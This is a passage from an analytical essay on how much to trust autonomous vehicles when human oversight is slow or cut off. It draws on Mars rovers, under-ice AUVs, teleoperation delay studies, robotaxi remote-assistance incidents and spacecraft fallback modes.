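*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, over 2.5 km of unexplored terrain, AEGIS picked the most desired kind of target more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. JPL's corresponding figures for the first four years are more than 86% and less than 20%. By May 2026, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

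These results are good evidence for letting a vehicle choose on the spot. People chose the preset angle before anyone had seen the place, and a fairly simple program using pictures of the rocks did far better. However, a scientist with the same pictures might do better still, and comparing AEGIS with blind aiming doesn't test that. People also decide what counts as a good target and when to use AEGIS, and they lose a few laser shots if it chooses badly.

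### AutoNav

An error by AutoNav, the self-driving software on Perseverance, can cause a much greater loss. The software maps the ground ahead from pairs of images and steers around hazards and the keep-out zones that human planners have drawn. Scientists still choose the destinations, as Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025) notes.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that over 90% of about 42 km of driving by Perseverance up to 11 December 2025 was autonomous. However, their breakdown by driving mode puts 75% in the mode in which the rover avoids hazards itself and another 23% in one in which it follows a path sent from Earth. The higher figure may use a broader definition of autonomous driving, so 75% is the safer measure of how often the rover could choose its own way. Both figures are far above the roughly 6% that IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance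 Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives for Curiosity.

Perseverance made its longest one-day drive in June 2025, covering 411.7 m, all but about 9 m of it in hazard-avoiding mode. It had more trouble in late 2024, on ground with almost no visible features. Its visual odometry, which measures the rover's movement by tracking features from one picture to the next, failed 34 times along a 75 m stretch, and two drives ended in faults.

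For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They knew the ground was firm, and that the rover's designers expected it to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 m without moving forward. The rover then crossed the rest of the stretch. People had set the rules AutoNav drove under and had to judge when it was safe to relax them.

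### From Mars to harder places

Those 34 failures were 42% of the mission's visual odometry failures, so there were about 80 in total. Perseverance survived them because a rover that has lost track of its movement can usually stop and wait for its planners. If an AUV lost track of its position 80 times under drifting ice, its operators would probably lose it. The rover's record is therefore good evidence of how often its software needs help, but much weaker evidence of what would happen without it.

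Luebbers, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration*, imagine a rover on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, with a few weeks to explore before radiation and a battery it cannot recharge end its mission. Each message to Earth would use time and power. Engineers would know too little about the terrain to plan its drives in advance and could not direct it as closely as they direct a Mars rover, so it would have to choose some of its own goals.

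| Vehicle | Can it stop and wait? | Whom might it hurt? | When can people correct its course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Nearly always | Nobody | Usually within a day or so |
| Europa rover | Yes, but waiting uses up its short life | Nobody | Seldom, and after a long delay |
| AUV under ice | Until its battery runs low, if the water and ice allow | Rarely anyone | Often only after it returns |
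| Driverless car | Only where stopping is safe | Passengers and anyone nearby | Within seconds, if the decision can wait |

The space record provides no evidence about safety around bystanders, because none of these systems has had to avoid one. A robotaxi company has to supply that evidence from its own driving on roads. AutoNav has also never had to choose between scientific goals while running down a battery that could not be recharged, as the Europa rover would.

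The software may also differ. Luebbers and colleagues observe that space agencies have often used deterministic software that engineers can verify, unlike many modern systems that learn from data. AEGIS, for example, finds rocks by detecting edges. A sonar classifier that learned from thousands of labelled images may make mistakes that are harder to predict, and a good record for AEGIS is weak evidence about those mistakes.

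Operators elsewhere could still extend trust gradually, as NASA did with AEGIS. It started in 2010 on the Opportunity rover, where it chose subjects for a camera and a mistake wasted a photograph. It later aimed lasers on Curiosity and Perseverance. An AUV could begin by choosing what to photograph, and its operators could let it choose where to take samples once they had graded enough of its choices.

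### Situations that nobody tested

The guidelines recommend more testing where oversight is weak, but tests can cover only a small part of what might happen, so they cannot fully resolve the MUM interviewees' worry about situations outside a machine's training. For example, Remote Agent's planner might have had to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in its two-day experiment. Its testers could not try them all, so they identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests around them.

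The tests exposed two new bugs and indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible starting times. The method was efficient, but it relied on the testers' knowledge of the planner's model. Nobody can make a similar list for an unexplored seabed. Bernard and colleagues acknowledged that engineers did not yet have methods to characterise how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations.

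Model checking can cover events that no test has produced, but only in a simplified model that people build. Reducing about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to 500 took Havelund and colleagues some 12 weeks of work. The method can find a deadlock, but it can't predict how a classifier will label an animal missing from its training images.

Stricter governance also helps. Before the flight, a review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to Remote Agent, including six of the last ten. Each repair would have needed thorough new tests and time was running out, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug alone and keep the probe out of situations that would trigger it. That was prudent for a two-day experiment whose goals people had chosen, but the operators of an AUV in unknown water have much less control over the situations it meets.

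Supporters of autonomy can reply that people are also badly prepared for novelty. When Perseverance began climbing out of its crater in 2024, its planners expected an easy slope because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The slope turned out to be much looser, and drive after drive ended in a fault. The planners then spotted rocks on the northern side where the wheels might grip better, and tried driving across the slope, driving backwards, and doing both at once. The climb took about three weeks.

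The same people who predicted badly recovered well, but to do so they needed fresh information after each drive and a rover that stayed put while they thought. An operator whose AUV is under the ice can seldom count on either. The case for trusting the vehicle is still most convincing where the link is worst, because the person who would otherwise decide knows even less about the situation than the vehicle does.

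People differ from one another, an advantage that better sensors won't remove. Twenty operators facing the same strange situation will probably make a variety of choices, some of them good, while twenty AUVs with identical software may well all make the same mistake. Anyone who trusts such vehicles to decide should send one into unfamiliar water and study what it did there before sending the rest.

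## Does oversight through a slow or broken link improve decisions?

Operators who study a vehicle's recordings after a dive can correct its mistakes only after it has made them. Many want to correct the vehicle while it is still away. They assume that a person's decision will usually be better than the vehicle's, even if it comes late and is based on incomplete information. People who would trust the vehicle doubt this. Researchers have run experiments on delay since at least the 1940s, but most of the experiments measured how well people steer, which is only part of what an overseer does.

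### Moving and waiting

The best-known early experiments took place at MIT. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a simple remote hand that responded up to 3.2 seconds late. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) studied simple and complex tasks and found that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one.

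This habit makes the cost of delay predictable. Leaving out the operator's reaction time, the relation is roughly:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

A job that takes 20 seconds without delay and requires waiting out the delay eight times takes 48 seconds when the delay is 3.5 seconds. The same job would take a little over two minutes with an AUV 10 km away and more than three hours with a vehicle on Mars at its average distance from Earth.

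Ferrell's remote hand could only move in two directions and grip. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) repeated the test with an arm that copied most of the operator's arm movements. Black created a 3.5-second delay by running video tape from one recorder to another 26 inches away. Three people, a tiny sample, stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. As in Ferrell's test, the time they took grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay did the most harm to the final positioning, which needed the most precision.

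Operators can stay accurate over a delayed link by pausing between movements, but only if the task allows them to pause. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, found that people began pausing this way once the delay passed about 1.5 seconds. This slowed them down but kept them on the path they were tracing. When the researchers set the pace, accuracy fell sharply beyond 1.5 seconds and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. Currents and traffic also set the pace for a vehicle's operator.

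Driving remotely is especially hard when the link is delayed. *Model Following Control Strategies and Human Interface Techniques* (Hall, 2004) describes a 1962 experiment by Adams in which highly trained drivers were off course 2% of the time with no delay, 15% with a half-second delay and 75% with a two-second delay. Hall also cites Warrick's 1949 finding that a delay of only 60 milliseconds made people perform worse even when they did not notice it. A remote driver may therefore steer worse because of a delay without realizing it.

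### Choosing a goal instead of steering

An operator can wait less often by sending the vehicle a destination instead of a stream of steering commands. *Comparison of tele-operation and supervisory control for navigation and driving* (Witus, Ellis and colleagues, 2010) studied this for military ground robots. In their "point-and-go" method, the operator marks a goal on the driving screen and the robot works out the turns and speeds to reach it. They compared three versions of the method with direct driving while varying the link quality and the roughness of the ground.

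*Towards an immersive user interface for waypoint navigation of mobile robots* (2020) later tested a similar method in simulation on 37 people wearing virtual reality headsets. Delay significantly affected direct control, but it had no significant effect on performance, workload or ease of use when people set waypoints. Most participants also preferred waypoints, although some may have felt sick, as the researchers warn that the headsets can cause sickness. A sample of 37 could miss a small effect of delay, but the contrast with direct control is what we would expect from supervisory control.

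### Predicting the vehicle's movements

Some jobs still need close steering. A predictive display can help by showing the operator the likely result of each command before the vehicle's signal arrives, as the NASA software does when it draws a robot's expected path.

Hall's review gives several measurements of the benefit. In 1964, drivers with a predictive display kept control of the vehicle from Adams's experiment despite a delay of 2.6 seconds, the time a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. They drove at about 2 m/s, more than twice the speed at which Adams had found the vehicle uncontrollable. In 1992, Matsumoto tested a robot arm with delays of up to 8 seconds. Without a prediction, each extra second of delay added about 22 seconds to the job. With a prediction, picking up and placing objects took only 40–60% longer than with no delay. The prediction was not precise enough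 to help much with fitting a part into a hole.

Hall's own experiment used a related aid called a command display. The operator flies an ideal on-screen vehicle that responds immediately. The real vehicle receives the resulting path and follows it with its own controller. Eighteen people flew a simulated underwater vehicle through five hoops, making about 5,500 runs in total.

| Average time to finish the course | No delay | 1.25-second delay |
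|---|---|---|
| Ordinary display | 63.5 s | 91.1 s |
| Command display | 68.2 s | 61.8 s |

The command display cut the time by 32% when there was a delay. It made people 7.4% slower when there was no delay, perhaps because small differences between the ideal vehicle and the real one confused them. The delayed runs with the command display were slightly faster than the undelayed runs with the ordinary display, but everybody did the undelayed runs first, so practice may explain the difference.

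These displays predict the vehicle's motion but not changes around it. They can show where a car will be after it turns, but not that a cyclist has since moved into the same space.

A prediction can also help an operator notice a fault, by showing what the vehicle should have done alongside what it did. Hall describes experiments from 1971 in which Kelley and Prosin made part of a simulated vehicle's stabilising system fail. Operators virtually always lost control without a prediction, but kept some control in about half the cases when they had one. Those with a prediction were no faster on average at detecting gross failures, but they noticed small changes much sooner. This is some of the best evidence that a good display can help a person oversee a vehicle as well as steer it.

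### Limiting the operator's commands

Software on the vehicle can also protect it from commands based on outdated video. *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications* (Witus, Hunt and Janicki, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal robot fitted with software that filtered the operator's joystick commands, lowered the speed limit as the delay grew, and stopped the robot when the commands and video fell out of sync.

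The right speed limit depends on the delay. If a robot must not travel more than half a metre before its operator can respond, it can move at 0.5 m/s with a one-second delay but only 0.1 m/s with a five-second delay. The team showed that its methods worked on a real robot, but we cannot determine from a demonstration how many accidents they would prevent.

Command limits also transfer some authority from the operator to the vehicle. The MUM interviewee who wanted to be able to override all of the vehicle's programming would presumably want to override these limits too. Overriding them may be reasonable for someone with a current view of the scene, but the robot applies its limits most strictly when the operator's view is most out of date.

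### Running a copy of the ship's software ashore

None of these aids gives the operator new information once the link fails. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes covering short gaps with an exact copy of the ship's decision software, run in the control centre and given the same information as the original. If the link failed, the operator's camera and radar pictures would go blank, but the copy would continue from the last data and show what the ship was probably doing. It might also pick up position signals from other vessels nearby.

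The copy would soon go out of date, as Porathe acknowledges. Two ships heading towards each other at 12 knots each close the distance by 3.7 km in five minutes. The autonomous ship might detect the other vessel and turn, while the copy, lacking that information, would carry straight on. The operator would then see a convincing picture of the ship in the wrong place. A better display would show a widening area in which the ship might be.

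The copy would also share the original's mistakes. If the ship's software mistook a small wooden boat for a wave before the link failed, the copy would too, so the operator could not treat their agreement as evidence that the ship was right. Porathe presents the proposal as a concept and had not yet interviewed any operators about it.

### People who monitor

Most overseers of autonomous vehicles do little steering. They watch a vehicle that decides for itself or approve its proposals, which leads to different mistakes than steering does.

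*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. An operator may accept a bad recommendation, or overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. *Rubber stamping* means approving proposals without assessing them. Automation bias can cause it, and so can the pressure to keep up with a fast vehicle, as Albrecht and colleagues warn. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is around the vehicle, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. People can lose it just by watching a reliable machine for a long time, because their attention drifts.

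Porathe's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the airliner's speed, and the automation handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crew could not make sense of their screens, and all 228 people aboard died. Those pilots were in the cockpit and had no communication delay. MUNIN, an earlier project on unmanned ships that Porathe worked on, planned for one person ashore to monitor up to six ships. When an alarm sounded, that person would usually know less about the ship than the pilots knew about their plane.

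Even an attentive reviewer can make decisions worse if the vehicle already decides well. The table uses a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 80% of the vehicle's mistakes but also rejects 2% of its sound decisions.

| Vehicle's error rate | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 decisions | Sound decisions rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 19 |
| 1% | 8 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 20 |

If the vehicle makes mistakes in 1% of its decisions, the reviewer rejects more good decisions than they catch bad ones. The review is still worthwhile if a mistake does more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is easily the case when the mistake is a collision and the rejection delays the vehicle by a minute. At an error rate of 0.1%, a mistake would have to do more than 25 times as much harm. A low-bandwidth link probably makes the reviewer miss more mistakes and reject more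 good decisions, since they see less of what they are judging.

People sometimes catch mistakes, but to justify having them review decisions, an operator also needs to know how often they reject sound ones and how much harm each rejection does. Stopping a rover for a day is usually harmless, but the Smith interviewees had good reason to worry about someone aborting a spacecraft's manoeuvre halfway.

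### When contact returns

Monitoring is hardest just after a gap in contact. Suppose an AUV 10 km away has been out of contact for two hours and has stored a 32-byte report every minute. Sending all 120 reports at 100 bits a second takes about five minutes, during which the vehicle travels another 460 m. If it sends the newest report first, the operator soon learns where it is but not how it got there. If it sends the oldest first, the operator spends several minutes reading about situations that have already ended.

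An operator with a slow or broken link may mistakenly override a correct decision by the vehicle. For example, an AUV that has left its route to avoid an ice ridge looks much like a lost one to an operator who knows only its position, and the operator may order it straight back towards the ridge. A short message explaining the last course change would be more useful here than a long list of positions.

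Porathe suggests a screen for this kind of moment, which would open automatically with an alarm. It would show the situation, the software's interpretation of it, the action the software intends, a few alternatives, and a countdown to the deadline for a decision. The ship might already be carrying out its preferred plan, so it would still have a plan if the operator replied slowly. The operator would get only decisions that allow roughly one to ten minutes, and the ship would handle anything faster by itself.

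But the screen could encourage automation bias, because it shows the software's recommendation to an operator who has little other information. It also won't open if the software hasn't detected a problem, and it will show the wrong information if the software has misdiagnosed one. Operators could reduce the bias by looking at the sensor data before they see the recommendation, but this would use up some of those few minutes.

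### The school bus in Austin

A remote operator can give a bad answer even over a good link. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up children from the other side of the road on 12 January 2026.

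The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus, and the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan replied "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, which is illegal in Texas, but didn't hit anyone.

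The car had been right to stop, and the human agent's answer led it to break the law. Delay probably did not cause the error, because the car was standing still and Waymo's usual delay to agents in the United States is a fraction of a second. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its report in March. The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and either meaning allowed the car to proceed. Asking about the bus and its signals separately would at least make the agent check both.

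Drivers at the scene did no better. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

Waymo's software had already made similar mistakes or received similar bad advice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a news report that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). That count doesn't separate the software's own mistakes from those that followed an agent's answer, so it can't show whether agents prevented more violations than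 they caused.

Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear image will often make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller.

The Austin school district proposed a simpler remedy. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the busiest school pick-up and drop-off times, and the company refused, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. With this restriction, Waymo would have lost some journeys on school days, but nobody would have had to rely on the software or the agent around a bus at those times.

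### Harm that did not happen

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between two queued vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and that the girl had minor injuries. A remote agent helped afterwards by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, but could hardly have prevented the collision, because the girl appeared too suddenly for a remote person to respond.

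Agents have a better chance of preventing harm when a car stops and sends them a question. But when an agent answers correctly about a school bus, the car waits at the bus and nobody investigates. The cameras on the Austin bus were there to record vehicles that fail to stop, so they provided evidence of the agent's wrong answer but would have had nothing to record if the answer had been right.

This can badly distort the public record. Suppose agents handle 10,000 requests from cars, which would have made 300 mistakes without help. The agents make 50 mistakes, including 20 that the cars would have avoided. They have prevented 270 mistakes and added 20, but outsiders can see at most the 50 that remain. Outsiders might conclude that remote assistance is dangerous even though it has reduced mistakes by five-sixths. Agents could also add more mistakes than they prevent, and a company would hide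 this if it publicised only the mistakes its agents caught.

Companies could test whether remote agents improve decisions by having each car record, before an agent replies, what it would do on its own. This should be practical for Waymo, whose cars keep working on a problem while they wait. Someone independent would then have to judge a sample of the cars' and agents' answers, because the company has an interest in the result.

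### Where remote people have helped

Mars missions offer better records of success, because planners can compare a rover's data from before and after they intervene. When Perseverance's drives kept failing on the loose slope of its crater, its planners used new pictures to find firmer ground and got it out. The drivers who revised Claude's route between the sand ripples had ground-level photographs that Claude lacked, though we can't know whether the original route would have failed. On the seabed, scientists chose where SHARC should place its probe and let the software control the arm.

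In each of these cases, the remote people supplied knowledge or a goal that the machine lacked, and the machine could wait for them without much danger, so even the long delay to Mars did little harm. A long wait for a better-informed person is often better than a quick answer from someone who knows less than the vehicle. The Austin car could wait too, but its agent gave a wrong answer about a scene the car could already see.

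Planners can sometimes arrange these conditions for an AUV. They could have it stop at the edge of modem range before each new stretch of ice, and reserve enough battery to wait while an operator compares its latest readings with older surveys. The operator could then choose the next stretch or recall the vehicle while it can still receive the command.

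## What should a vehicle do when contact is lost?

An AUV waiting at the edge of modem range may never receive its operator's command. Its designers have to decide beforehand how long it should wait before treating the silence as lost contact, and what fallback behaviour it should then follow. A vehicle also needs a fallback when something else prevents it from continuing, such as a fault or an unanswered question. Some of the best-documented failures began that way, while the link was still working.

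### Noticing that the link has failed

A vehicle can detect a lost link only by registering that an expected message has not arrived. Operators therefore often have the control station send a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals. The vehicle counts missed heartbeats, or runs a timer that restarts with each one, and begins its fallback when the count or timer reaches a set limit.

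If the limit is short, the vehicle will raise false alarms, because even a working link drops messages. If it is long, a vehicle that really has lost contact carries on for longer under its old instructions. Suppose an AUV moving at 1.5 m/s expects a heartbeat every minute, and a working link loses 30% of them at random. Over a 24-hour mission, the choice looks like this:

| Misses in a row before the fallback | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Distance covered since the last message |
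|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | Almost 100% | 270 m |
| 5 | 2.4 | 91% | 450 m |
| 8 | 0.07 | 6% | 720 m |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 900 m |

With a limit of three, false alarms would interrupt the AUV's survey about once an hour. Raising the limit from five to eight removes nearly all the false alarms but lets the AUV travel 270 m farther. The extra distance hardly matters in the open ocean, but it could put the vehicle in a shipping lane outside a harbour.

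Real links also fail in bursts. If a ridge of rock blocks every message for 12 minutes, even a limit of ten causes a false alarm each time the AUV passes behind it. Designers therefore have to measure how long ordinary gaps last, as well as how many messages go missing.

This method is no use under an ice shelf, because the planners expect the vehicle to be out of contact for most of the dive. The vehicle needs a trigger it can detect on its own, such as a low battery, a fault, or too much time since it last confirmed its position.

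### Cassini's command-loss timer

Spacecraft designers can usually afford to wait much longer. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes the timer on Cassini, which NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997. It counted down in seconds from a starting value of several days and returned to that value whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the software treated the spacecraft as unable to receive commands, and would respond as follows:

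1. It would switch to a spare oscillator, enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command.
2. It would start replacing its radio units with their spares, waiting five to seven hours after each group of changes.
3. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it would switch to its spare main computer, which would begin the whole sequence again.
4. Once a command got through, it would stop, reset the timer and keep the equipment that had worked.

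The waits between changes are essential because they give engineers time to respond. A signal took about three hours to travel from Cassini at Saturn to Earth and back. If the spacecraft had changed its radio every hour, a command that engineers sent in response to its latest signal would have arrived after the next change. A wait of five to seven hours gave them time for about two round trips.

The timer keeps running whether the receiver is broken or the team has chosen not to transmit. Before the Sun interrupts commands to Mars for a couple of weeks, for example, a team has to make sure its spacecraft's timer will not run out during that time.

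### Safe mode

In safe mode, a spacecraft cancels the commands it was carrying out, shuts off nonessential equipment, and turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature safe. It also sets its radio to a simple, known configuration. In safe mode, Cassini pointed its main antenna at the Sun. Seen from Saturn, Earth is always within about 6 degrees of the Sun, so a spacecraft that had lost track of its orientation could find Earth's approximate direction by finding the Sun.

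The drawback of this safety is a very slow link. Cassini sent only 5 bits a second in safe mode, so a 32-byte report like the AUV's would have taken 51 seconds. When the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter restarted its computer and entered safe mode, it sent 40 bits a second until its team raised the rate more than 10,000-fold, according to JPL's *Orbiter puts itself into precautionary mode*.

Cassini's designers originally allowed two weeks for people to diagnose a fault and restart normal work. The fallback still put the spacecraft in a safe state after it reached Saturn in 2004, but two weeks had become too long to wait. Cassini now needed three small course corrections on each orbit and could drift off its planned tour while it waited. The team had prepared for this by programming it to change its antenna configuration and raise its data rate to 1,896 bits a second automatically, an hour after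 entering safe mode.

Cassini entered safe mode six times up to November 2010. Omissions in operators' commands caused two of these entries, cosmic rays caused two, and a misaligned star sensor and an oversensitive setting caused one each. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, says that designers are not usually required to protect against operator errors. Safe mode handled them anyway because it puts the spacecraft in the same condition whatever went wrong, so it can handle faults that nobody listed beforehand.

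But safe mode would sometimes destroy the mission. In 2004, Cassini had to fire its main engine to slow down enough for Saturn to capture it. If it had stopped halfway and waited for instructions, it could have flown past the planet. Morgan explains that during critical events like this, finishing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. A fault may interrupt the commands briefly, but the spacecraft then resumes them without waiting for Earth.

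### Six fallbacks

Other vehicles face this difficulty more often because their surroundings change more. In the table, stopping means staying where the vehicle comes to rest, and holding position means using power to stay in place against wind or current.

| Fallback | A setting where it is safe | A setting where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A Mars rover on firm, level ground | A car in front of a fire station |
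| Hold position | An AUV with a full battery, waiting for a relay boat in open water | An AUV under ice with just enough charge to get out |
| Surface | Open water away from shipping | Under an ice shelf, or close to a hostile navy |
| Return | An AUV under ice that retraces a route it has just travelled | An uncrewed boat whose home ship has sunk |
| Continue | A spacecraft firing its engine to enter orbit | A car with a person trapped beneath it |
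| Shut down | An AUV on the surface with divers beside its propeller | A spacecraft that needs heaters to keep its fuel from freezing |

Planners can improve some of these choices by making them more specific. For example, a vehicle returning under unfamiliar ice may do better to retrace its route than to take a shorter one it hasn't travelled, according to Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*. Retracing the route requires enough battery for the longer journey.

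### Two losses under Antarctic ice

Autosub2, a British research AUV, was lost on its second mission under an ice shelf. Griffiths and Trembanis date the loss to 16 February 2005 in *Eliciting expert judgement for the probability of AUV loss*, and place it beneath 250 m of ice, some 15 km in from the edge of the Fimbulisen shelf. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, the team knew exactly where the vehicle was from its beacon but could not reach it.

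The official inquiry could not examine Autosub2, so it estimated how likely each explanation for the loss was. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It thought the most likely root cause was a fault from manufacture or assembly, at 52%, followed by maintenance at 25%, and it put operations at only 7%. It also called the design team's lack of a formal risk assessment procedure a major management weakness.

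The possible abort is the more troubling explanation, because it would mean that the safety system may have caused the loss of Autosub2 after a fault the vehicle could have survived. The fault log of Autosub3, its successor, records missions that "aborted (to surface)". This is sensible in open water, where a vehicle at the surface can report its position and wait for a ship. A vehicle that tries to surface beneath 250 m of ice will press against the underside and stay there.

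Griffiths and Trembanis give an example of how much the surroundings matter. In 1999, a software bug left an earlier Autosub circling in the North Sea, where its team found it easily by listening for its acoustic signal. In the paper's worked example, an expert estimates the chance that this bug would lead to the vehicle's loss in four settings:

| Setting | Chance of loss |
|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% |
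| Coast | 0.3% |
| Sea ice | 10% |
| Ice shelf | 70% |

These are one expert's judgements, and others might disagree. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes a later exercise in which ten experts assessed 63 Autosub3 faults and incidents. When the experts disagreed, they seemed to split into optimists and pessimists. The paper also includes the support ship in its calculation, because surfacing beneath sea ice is much less dangerous when an icebreaker can fetch the vehicle.

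At Pine Island Glacier, the Autosub3 team started each run under the ice with five hours in open water to catch faults while people could still follow the vehicle's progress and send an abort signal (*Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Exploration of the Ocean Cavity*). Autosub3 then covered 510 km in 94 hours beneath the ice shelf. This check works best against faults that appear early, and would have missed the North Sea bug, which took at least seven hours to appear.

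Ran, a seven-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg, travelled more than 1,000 km beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf over 27 days in 2022, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. On a return visit in early 2024, it did not reach its meeting point after the last planned mission of the cruise. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme it was working for, says that searches by acoustic instruments, helicopter and drones found nothing, and that Ran is very likely still under the ice shelf. The programme dates the loss to the first weekend of February, but *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) had already reported it on 31 January.

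Ran's team had no continuous contact with the vehicle under the ice and programmed its routes in advance. They built up missions in stages, starting near the seabed and outside the ice, and used what they learned to plan the survey of the ice above. For most of a dive, they could not tell from Ran's silence whether something had gone wrong. The missed meeting effectively served as their timeout, and by then they could not send the vehicle a command.

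Without the vehicle, we can't tell whether Ran's fallback never started, failed, or worked and left it stuck. Thieme and Utne note in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation* that only a few reports on lost AUVs are available. Designers therefore have very little evidence about which fallbacks work under ice shelves.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A driverless car has the opposite problem, because almost any fallback affects someone nearby. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but ran into her. It stopped briefly, then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

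Cruise said in its recall notice the following month that the software had wrongly classed the crash as a side impact and so commanded the car to pull out of traffic. The car had not lost contact with anybody. It was carrying out a standard fallback, leaving the traffic lane before stopping, which would have been considerate to other drivers after a minor scrape. A technical review that Cruise's lawyers commissioned concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

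Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. Staying still is better when the software cannot rule out a person under the car, because blocking a lane does much less harm than dragging someone. The rule depends on the car detecting that it has hit something. It also makes a car more likely to block the road, which seemed a minor problem until many cars did so at once.

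### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, they sometimes sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the company's early deployment. These requests surged during the outage and became backlogged. Some cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion.

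The consequences emerged at a hearing in March 2026. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews did at least two of those retrievals. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

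The rule to stop and ask was reasonable for any one of these cars, but it failed because they all met the same problem at once. Suppose 1,500 cars each send one request that takes a minute to answer. The roughly 70 agents that Waymo later reported having on duty worldwide would need about 21 minutes to answer them all, even if no other car needed help. By then, many of the cars would have reached another dark signal.

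Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the remote assistance system treats each car separately. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. I think the design was also partly to blame, because the company had given its cars a fallback that depended on people being free to answer.

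Waymo suspended its service that day, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the March hearing, it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity.

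The cars should probably ask fewer questions at dark junctions. Waiting for answers had become very disruptive, and the cars evidently crossed thousands of these junctions without serious trouble. But Waymo has not shown how often an agent answered that it was unsafe to go, and we need that figure to judge the risk of dropping the question.

The change also deals mainly with power cuts. An earthquake or a failed mobile network could leave hundreds of cars needing help for some other reason at the same moment. A more general remedy would be to limit the whole fleet when the queue for help passed a certain length. The company would then stop accepting passengers and send cars that were still moving to places where they could park. Cars would need to store a list of such places in case the network failed too.

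### Losing a vehicle to an opponent

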